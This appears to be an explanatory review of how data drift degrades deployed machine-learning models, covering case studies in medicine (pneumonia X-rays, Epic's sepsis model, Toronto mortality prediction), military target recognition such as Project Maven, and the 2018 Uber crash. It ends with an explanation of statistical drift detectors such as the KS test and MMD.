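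A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for over 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of an image were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia appeared on 41.1% of the ward images but 32.8% of the emergency ones. A model trained and used in a single hospital can therefore also rely on where an image was taken to predict pneumonia.

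To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia frequency of 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on their combined test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When its frequency was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images but was only 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who looked only at the combined images would have chosen the network trained on unequal frequencies. The fall in Indiana is less well established than the rise on the combined images, because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap. The mechanism resembles the shortcut that Yang and colleagues found when different classes were common in different domains.

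The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly due to an inflated baseline. Of the three networks, the one trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana.

Differences in labelling could explain part of the loss of performance between NIH and Mount Sinai. At both hospitals, software produced the labels from radiologists' reports, but the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The same image could therefore be labelled differently at the two hospitals, which is a form of concept drift. The patients differed too, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, many of them too ill to go to the radiology department.

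Precision depended mainly on how common pneumonia was. With the threshold set for 95% recall, the Mount Sinai network had a precision of 48% at its own hospital and 1.4% at NIH. If its false-positive rate had stayed the same, the lower frequency of pneumonia would still have reduced precision to about 2%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to a severe infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external test in 2021, which *Transforming sepsis management* describes as a Michigan study. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model's AUC in that test was 0.63, its recall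 33% and its precision 12%, so it missed two-thirds of the cases and about seven in eight alarms were false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic had reported better results, but drift may not explain the difference. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that one cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Even on the same patients, a model with this input can do well in a test that includes predictions made after the order and much worse in one that counts only earlier predictions.

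In 2022 Epic released a second version, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The first version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. With the threshold set for 60% recall, precision was 7% to 14% for the first version and 13% to 26% for the second.

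Because both versions scored the same patients, a change in patients or in the definition of sepsis cannot explain the improvement. It could come from the local tuning, which reduces drift between training and operational data, or from the new design. Wong and colleagues could not separate these, because all four health systems had tuned the model. Tuning did not make the results uniform:

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
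|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, recall would have been well below 60%. Each hospital therefore needs to choose its threshold from its own data.

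Part of the variation may come from how long patients stay. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, and a patient without sepsis counted as a false alarm if any score exceeded the threshold, so longer stays gave more chances for a false alarm. If each score independently had a 0.2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm would be 2% for a patient with 11 scores and 17% for one with 93. Real scores for the same patient are strongly correlated, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Length of stay also can't explain all the variation, because AUC still ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 when Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately for sepsis in the following four hours. They suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients who develop it in hospital, and these patients were more common in Michigan and Oregon.

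The exclusions in the last row of the table make the reported recall too favourable. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to 42%.

### Outcome definitions, patient mix and workflow

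Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the score depends on what counts as sepsis. They ran the second Epic version on 198,494 hospital stays and emergency visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. They then identified the sepsis cases according to three definitions:

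| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

With the same model, patients and period, the AUC varies by 0.09 depending on how sepsis is defined. That is almost as large as the variation across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, using Sepsis-3 throughout. A hospital that changed its definition between two evaluations could therefore mistake the resulting change in AUC for drift.

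The choice of patients affects AUC even more. Under Sepsis-3, AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.92 for emergency patients who went home. It was 0.89 for both groups together, because the second group is large and almost never has sepsis, so comparing it with admitted patients adds many pairs that are easy to rank. Combining two hospitals in the pneumonia test had the same effect. The title of the 2021 Epic study refers to hospitalised patients, so its AUC of 0.63 is not directly comparable with figures that include emergency visits.

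Using a model can also change the labels. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture of a body fluid and give antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to do both, a patient with organ dysfunction becomes a sepsis case and the alarm counts as correct. Early treatment can also prevent the organ dysfunction, so that a useful alarm counts as false. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, doctors saw only the second version's alarms, so that version could have looked better because its alarms prompted cultures and antibiotics. The number of sepsis cases stayed at its earlier level, but the alarms may still have influenced which patients became cases.

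At Mass General Brigham the doctors did not see the scores, so the model could not influence its own labels. Its AUC under Sepsis-3 was still 0.89, well within the range at the four other health systems. This suggests that changes in doctors' behaviour were not the main reason for the second version's good results. Dutta and colleagues also calculated weekly performance and detected no drift, although less than six months is a short time to look for it.

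### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital data abruptly. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis-alert system that had to be switched off because it could not adapt to the changing patients. The paper does not give the system's accuracy before and after the change, so the example does not show how much performance fell.

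Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, measured performance through the first wave of COVID-19. Their dataset contains 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network estimated the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia and lung opacity. When COVID-19 arrived, a drift detector that compared images and model outputs with earlier ones detected a change after some delay, but the network's average AUC barely changed.

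The simplest explanation is that the network continued to work well for the findings it was trained to detect. COVID-19 often appears on an X-ray as opacities in both lungs, which already had a label, but the disease itself was a new class. The network could therefore maintain its score without being able to identify COVID-19.

The drift signal may also have had little to do with the appearance of COVID-19, because far fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses during the lockdown, which changed the mix of patients. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of monitoring for chest X-rays, starts from such disagreements between drift signals and performance, and examines what has changed and which response is justified.

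However, the stable average is weak evidence that nothing got worse. If the AUC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.10 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.007. When Kore and colleagues simulated drift by adding more patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

Errors in the labels could also have hidden a drop in performance. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may have become less accurate if radiologists described X-rays differently during the pandemic. Even with correct labels, the measured error rate can be wrong if the checked sample no longer represents the patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. If 90% of patients are men, its error rate is 9.2%. If 90% of patients are later women, the rate rises to 18.8%, but a hospital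 that still checks 90 men and 10 women each month will measure 9.2%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example as a reason to monitor the model's inputs as well as its performance.

### Changes in laboratory testing at Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found larger losses in performance when they looked at groups of patients separately. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used mostly laboratory results, imaging reports and administrative data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

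The clearest example involves two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). One hospital reduced its use of one test in 2015 and the other in 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first. When doctors order a test more or less often, the model's inputs change even if the patients are no different. The table gives some of the resulting changes, along with those from moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones.

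| Change | Group of patients | Change in AUC | Change in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer BNP tests | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Fewer BNP tests | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Fewer D-dimer tests | Tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Community to academic hospitals | Aged 65 or older | −0.05 | −0.02 |
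| Community to academic hospitals | Younger than 65 | +0.07 | −0.26 |

The last row shows why more than one measure is needed. The model ranked younger patients better at academic hospitals, but its average precision fell sharply. Label shift could explain this if deaths were rarer among those patients.

It is less certain that the changes in blood testing caused the other losses. A heart-failure test is not an obvious source of information about nervous system diseases, and any other change at the hospital in those years could have contributed. Single diagnosis groups at one hospital can also be small, and the chance variation from having few patients may be much larger than the standard deviations in the paper. Those are mostly a few hundredths and measure only how much the results varied when the network was trained five times with different random starting values.

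Death is a more reliable label than a diagnosis of sepsis, since there is little room for disagreement about whether a patient died. However, the labels include only deaths in hospital. If a hospital began sending more dying patients home or to hospices, the number of recorded deaths would fall even though just as many patients died.

Some changes did no harm and produced no drift signal. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks for heart muscle damage, and the drift detector found no shift.

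Subasri and colleagues also tested whether updating the model helps. They simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained it on recent patients whenever a detector signalled drift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and it worked best with the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long on new data erased what the model had learned earlier. They appear to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the benefit, which would make the result too favourable.

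The size of the benefit is unknown. The paper reports that updating the model raised AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it unchanged, but this figure is probably an error. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, close to guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 to 0.87 that the paper reports for its diagnosis groups. Updating may still have raised AUC by some other amount.

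Training on data from all seven hospitals raised average AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But tuning a model with increasing amounts of community hospital data steadily lowered its performance at academic hospitals, so more training data helps only if it resembles the operational data.

### The claim that 91% of models degrade

A frequently repeated statistic holds that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who ran simulations with four standard types of model on 32 datasets:

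- 15 datasets of flight delays, one for each of 15 US airports
- 11 of share prices
- 4 of waiting times at hospital outpatient facilities
- 2 of weather in Basel (temperature and humidity)

Every model predicted a number, such as the length of a delay, so none of the results concern classes or images. Vela and colleagues trained each model on one year of data ending at a date t₀, then tested it without retraining on data from dT days later. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and calculated the relative error

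E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. A relative error of 2 means that the MSE has doubled since training, which makes a typical error about 1.4 times as large.

Four model types and 32 datasets give 128 pairs, and the paper reports degradation in 91% of them, or about 116. It does not state how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count as degradation. A separate analysis in the paper treats a model as accurate while its relative error stays below 2, but the 91% is not tied to this threshold. The figure could therefore include increases too small for users to notice, and the paper describes cases in which errors rose only gradually or later fell again.

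Even with a clear threshold, 91% would not be a rate for deployed systems. The 128 pairs were not a random sample of models in use, and Vela and colleagues kept only pairs with good initial accuracy and datasets without abrupt changes. The pairs are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 datasets concern flights or shares. For example, share prices often rise together, and a random forest (one of the four model types) cannot predict a price above the highest in its training data. If the market rises for several years, the random forest's error will grow for all the shares for the same reason. Companies that forecast prices would normally retrain the model or choose one without this limitation.

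Vela and colleagues also argue that this "AI aging" is separate from data drift, because errors sometimes grew although the data looked stable. But the expected error of an unchanged model can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes. A lasting increase in error therefore implies drift, even if a graph of the values to be predicted does not show it. Their more useful finding is that some models are more sensitive to drift than others. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate.

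Results from hospital records are more varied. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) summarises several studies that tested models on data from later years. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Models of heart-surgery risk in the UK showed strong evidence of degradation between 2012 and 2019. Models of kidney injury ranked patients about equally well for nine years, but their probabilities became less accurate, which matters mainly to hospitals that use them to estimate each patient's risk.

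A similar figure is available for models tested in a different place instead of at a later time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on external data. If any decrease counts, about half would do worse by chance even without drift, so the more informative result is that nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. These algorithms are closer to models that hospitals might use, but they include only those with a published external test.

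### Missing results for rare classes

Few of these studies report results that could show whether performance falls most on rare classes. Zech and colleagues trained their networks to detect nine findings but reported external performance only for pneumonia. Hernias appeared on 227 of the 112,120 NIH images, so the study could also have tested how well detection of a rare finding transfers to other hospitals. The Indiana result would have been imprecise, though, because the data from there included only 46 hernias.

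Leaving out rare classes can raise a model's average score. Kore and colleagues excluded findings for which the network predicted too few positive or negative cases. They used samples of 500 X-rays to follow the arrival of COVID-19, so a finding present in 1% of patients would occur about five times per sample. If nine findings have an AUC of 0.85 and a rare tenth has 0.60, the average is 0.825. If the rare finding is then excluded for having too few cases, the average rises to 0.85 although the model has not improved.

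The sepsis studies report results by age, sex and ethnicity. Dutta and colleagues also separated the emergency department, wards and intensive care, which Wong and colleagues did not. For sepsis within eight hours under Sepsis-3, AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The model was weakest in intensive care, but these results do not show whether scarce training data or more complicated illnesses were responsible.

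Subasri and colleagues come closest to a useful test of whether having few training patients made a group's losses larger, because they measured losses for each diagnosis group. A full test would have to compare those losses with the number of training patients in each group and account for how difficult each group was to predict before the shift. Patients with tumours and those in palliative care already had some of the lowest AUCs without any shift.

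## Case reports from military tests and a road accident

Armed forces and car companies publish far fewer measurements than hospitals do. Most public evidence about how their systems handle new conditions comes from officials, journalists and accident investigators. These accounts describe single events, usually without the data behind them.

### The Air Force target-recognition test

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at an angle, and then several missiles in data from a different sensor almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time",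 although its confidence was about 90%, and he blamed the training data.

Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak", but three things changed at once:

- The new sensor may have produced images with a different resolution or contrast.
- The new angle changed the visible outline of a missile and hid most of its side.
- The larger number of missiles may have changed how hard it was to get an image right.

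Having more missiles in each image can lower the score even if the program recognises each missile as well as before. Suppose the program finds 70% of missiles, and an image counts as correct only if it finds every missile in it. Accuracy is then 70% with one missile per image and 0.7⁴, or 24%, with four, if the misses are independent. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force calculated accuracy, so the 25% could be a share of images, of missiles or of detections.

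The Air Force would have had to test all eight combinations of sensor, angle and number of missiles to separate the three effects. The experiments on changed viewpoints make the angle a plausible cause, but Simpson's account gives no way to estimate its share of the loss. The account also omits the program's accuracy in the original conditions, where it reportedly performed well, and the number of test images. That number matters because an accuracy of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81% with four images, but about 21% to 30% with 400.

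The gap between confidence and accuracy is the more useful result. An analyst who took a confidence of 90% literally would expect about ten errors in 100 answers but get 75. Mean confidence apparently stayed high here, whereas in the experiment with blurred ship images it fell, but too slowly to reflect the loss of accuracy.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such algorithms brittle. She says they fail when their training data contain too many images of one type, or too much sensor data from one vantage point, and too little data from other angles, distances and conditions. This agrees with Simpson's explanation and covers the changes of sensor and angle, but not the number of missiles. However, her account is general. Her definition of brittleness comes from a 2020 report, and nothing in the article indicates that she had examined this program.

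A shortage of training images may have made the problem worse. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from many angles, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get. Networks are also worse at learning to ignore changes in lighting or background when a class has few training images. Simpson did not say how many missile images were in the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

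Later accounts of the test contain errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the surface-to-surface missile as surface-to-air. In 2026 Air Force Times reported the 25% accuracy as occurring "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test of an experimental program, not field use.

### Accuracy figures for Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, the platform shows detections from image-recognition models on a map with many other kinds of data. The accuracy figures below are for object recognition, not the whole platform.

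The most quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives an accuracy of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that accuracy dropped in other environments. Air Force Times repeats both figures and, citing the same Bloomberg report, gives an accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

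The measurements are therefore from 2024 or earlier. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says she began writing about Maven in about 2023 and saw a demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps then. The figures may come from that period. Air Force Times still used the present tense for them in 2026.

Manson has since published a book on Maven that adds earlier episodes. In an interview with The Wire China, she describes failures in the Philippines and Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes Maven's first use in Somalia. The table gives the figures for all these episodes.

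| Conditions | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia, from 2017 | Less than half of detections correct | Kraus |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining in 2022 | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, 2024 or earlier | About 60% | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, 2024 or earlier | Below 30% | Air Force Times |
| Human analysts, 2024 or earlier | 84% | Air Force Times |

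The rows are not independent, because most, and perhaps all, go back to Manson's reporting. The bad-weather and Ukraine figures may even describe the same events. The figures in the rows may also measure different things. The Somalia figure is a precision, since it counts correct detections, while the others could be precision, recall or something else.

Even the difference between 60% and 30% is hard to interpret. If the overall figure includes tests in bad conditions, it understates accuracy in good ones. Suppose 30% of the test images showed bad conditions and accuracy on them was 25%. For overall accuracy to be 60%, accuracy on the other images would have to be 75%. The loss would then be 50 points, rather than the 35 points between 60% and 25%.

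The comparison with human analysts is weaker still. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Its members also argued that the tasks differed, since algorithms could search areas far too large for people and pass their findings to an analyst to check. The 84% may come from a later test that did include people, but a fair comparison would also require people and algorithms to work on the same images under similar time limits. Analysts would presumably do worse in bad weather too, but the published figures do not show by how much.

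The episodes in the Philippines and Ukraine are better evidence of drift. The algorithms had become good enough only in desert conditions, but in the Philippines the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow and could not detect when a tank had lost its turret. Snow is a change in environment, and a tank without a turret is an unfamiliar variety of a known object. If analysts needed "destroyed tank" as a separate label, destroyed tanks were also a new class.

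After these failures the team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson reports that the scores began to recover. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says the algorithms had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the team asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain them overnight.

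The recovery suggests that at least part of the loss was avoidable and that harder images were not the only cause. But the size of the recovery is unknown, and the team had more satellite imagery as well as retraining the algorithms. The war had begun in February, so melting snow may also have helped if scores kept rising into spring. If the team tested the new algorithms on further pictures of the same tank column, the scores would also overstate performance on tanks elsewhere.

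Poor labels may have contributed to low accuracy throughout, since a model trained on them can do badly in a desert as well as in snow. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them. Commercial labellers gave mixed results. Manson says problems remained in 2026, when the agency that oversees part of Maven had a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

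As of 2026, more is public about the use of the Maven Smart System than about its accuracy. CSIS reports that every US military command that directs operations in a region or field uses it in some form, as does NATO. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number doubles every six months, as Palantir claims, it would have reached about 80,000 a year later. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 made the system a "program of record", which gives it a formal place in the budget. The system now also includes large language models, but Manson says these do not find targets in images.

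CSIS states that performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no recognition scores. The assessment it cites from those exercises concerns productivity. It found that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, which does not establish how often the image models are right. Kraus notes that the programme has long been exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that its budget is classified, so outsiders have little chance to check. The 60% figure is therefore too old to describe the current models, and there is no newer public figure.

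### The 2018 Uber test-car accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had access to the car's recorded data, so this case is much better documented than the military ones.

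According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The table shows the result for Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
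|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. Without treating the situation as an emergency, its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking at up to 5 m/s³. At 45 miles per hour, a full stop within these limits takes about 42 metres. The car was about 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so even a correct prediction at that point could have let it stop in time, ignoring any processing delay.

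News reports in November 2019, including Fortune (2019) and Streetsblog (2019), quoted the NTSB's statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes this as a rule in the software rather than a gap in the training data. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

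The rule was a design assumption, not a result of data drift. More photographs of people crossing between junctions would not have changed it or stopped the software from discarding earlier positions. The assumption also did not fail because road conditions had changed. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, and their training included dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

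Data drift could have contributed to the classification errors. A person pushing a bicycle looks different from most pedestrians and cyclists, and the training data may have contained few such examples, especially at night. This is speculation, because the NTSB did not mention training data in its probable cause or contributing factors. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and its poor supervision of operators.

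After the accident, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a crossing at any point on the road and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In the company's simulation of the accident, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. However, this version had both better classification and better path prediction. The old rules might also have predicted the right path if the software had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, so the result does not establish which improvement was necessary.

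Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish datasets that under-represent some environments or scenarios from harmful choices and assumptions during development. Maven's failures outside the desert belong mainly to the first category, and Uber's rule for pedestrians to the second. New training images can improve performance in snow, but they do not correct a rule that programmers wrote by hand.

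### Why wartime data are hard to anticipate

A car company can collect more data on the roads where its cars will drive, but an army often cannot collect data from a war before it begins. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems need operational data that match the data used in their development and testing. He describes conflict environments as harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial, and concludes that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated.

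Maven's history gives examples of these difficulties. Fighting creates unfamiliar objects, such as tanks without turrets. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels in case of a war over Taiwan, and an algorithm eventually recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. The military had anticipated this class of object but still had trouble with the images, because harsh conditions affect the sensor as well as the scene. Manson reports that a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

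An opponent can also change the data on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Soldiers who learn that a detector misses covered vehicles can cover more of them. How often vehicles were covered in the past then becomes a poor guide to how often they will be, even in the same place and season.

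Some of the failures described here were predictable enough that "impossible to anticipate" is too strong. Snow in Ukraine in February and damaged tanks in a war are both to be expected. But planners may not know where the next war will be, which of many possible changes will matter most, or how large the loss in performance will be. Collecting images for every possible region would reduce the problem but would be very expensive, and retraining after a war has started takes time. Manson considers this delay critical because speed in the opening days is one of the main reasons for using AI.

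### Frequency, controls and cause

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. If Simpson's account is accurate, for example, a model's confidence can stay high when most of its answers are wrong. But case reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because they rarely include the number of systems that could have failed. Three failures would be a rate of 30% among ten systems moved to new conditions, but 0.3% among 1,000.

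The cases that become public are not a random sample either. An official may describe a striking failure as a warning, while secrecy hides other failures and successes, so it is unclear whether the public record makes military systems look better or worse than they are. Ten articles that quote the same Bloomberg figures provide no more evidence than one.

Case reports also usually lack a control, such as the second model that Koh and colleagues trained partly on later satellite pictures. Maven's retraining in Ukraine comes closest to one, but there is no public record of the old and new algorithms' scores on the same images. The Air Force test lacks even an accuracy figure for the original conditions.

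Without a control, it is easy to blame a failure on the wrong cause. On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether AI had identified the school as a target, because US forces used the Maven Smart System in that war. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the strike. Sources briefed on preliminary findings said the coordinates relied on outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed stale data that people had entered. An outdated record of a building is not data drift in an image-recognition model, and nothing in these accounts indicates that a model misclassified the school.

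## How drift detectors work and how they perform in tests

A drift detector is a statistical test of whether a batch of operational data differs from reference data. Most drift detectors need no correct labels for the new data, so they can raise an alarm long before anyone has checked the model's answers. Without a detector, operators may notice a change only when the model fails, as Maven's team did with snow in Ukraine.

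### From images to an alarm

The operator first chooses the reference data, which should represent conditions in which the model has done well. Images held back from training are usually a better choice than the training images, because a network can respond differently to images it has memorised. The reference data should also include normal variation, because a detector whose reference images all come from summer will raise an alarm every winter.

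Next, software reduces each image to a short list of numbers. A colour photograph of 500 by 500 pixels contains 750,000 numbers, and statistical tests on so many at once tend to be weak. The list can be a set of summary features, such as brightness and contrast, or an embedding from a neural network. Any reduction can hide a change, since two very different images may have the same brightness.

The operator then collects a batch of recent images to test, called a window. A larger window reveals smaller changes but takes longer to fill. The images should be reasonably independent. Two hundred consecutive video frames of the same field contain little more information than one frame, but a standard test treats them as 200 separate observations and may raise a false alarm.

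The test itself compares the window with the reference data. For a single feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

KS = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of images whose feature value is at most x, and the maximum is over all x. Suppose 20% of 1,000 reference images are at or below a certain brightness, but 45% of 200 new images are. The gap at that brightness is 0.25, so the KS statistic is at least 0.25.

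Last comes the alarm threshold. The operator picks a significance level α, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, which is usually 5%. For n reference images and m new ones, the statistic has to exceed roughly

√(½ · ln(2/α)) · √((n + m) / (n · m))

With 1,000 and 200 images, this critical value is about 0.105, so a gap of 0.25 raises an alarm.

Detectors usually test other features besides brightness. If 32 independent features are each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. Here α becomes 0.05/32, which raises the critical value to about 0.147. The brightness gap still exceeds this value, but it might not in a smaller window, because a gap of 0.25 is significant only with at least 31 new images, or 61 after the correction.

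### Comparing several features at once

Separate tests on each feature can miss a change in how the features relate to each other. DataEval gives the example of a sensor whose noise becomes correlated across channels when it was previously independent. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It relies on a kernel k(a,b), a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for images with similar embeddings and close to 0 for images with very different ones:

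MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.24. To test whether chance could produce this value, the software pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD² many times. If 3 out of 1,000 random splits give 0.24 or more, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) is about 0.003.

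Another approach is to train a domain classifier, a model that distinguishes old images from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each group and tests it on the other half. Without drift, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 100 old and 100 new test images, an accuracy of 60% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The images that the classifier most confidently labels as new also help people see what has changed. However, each window requires a new classifier and enough images to train it.

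A detector can also use the outputs of the model it monitors. For a model with ten classes, it runs ten KS tests, one on the predicted probabilities for each class. These tests need little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities.

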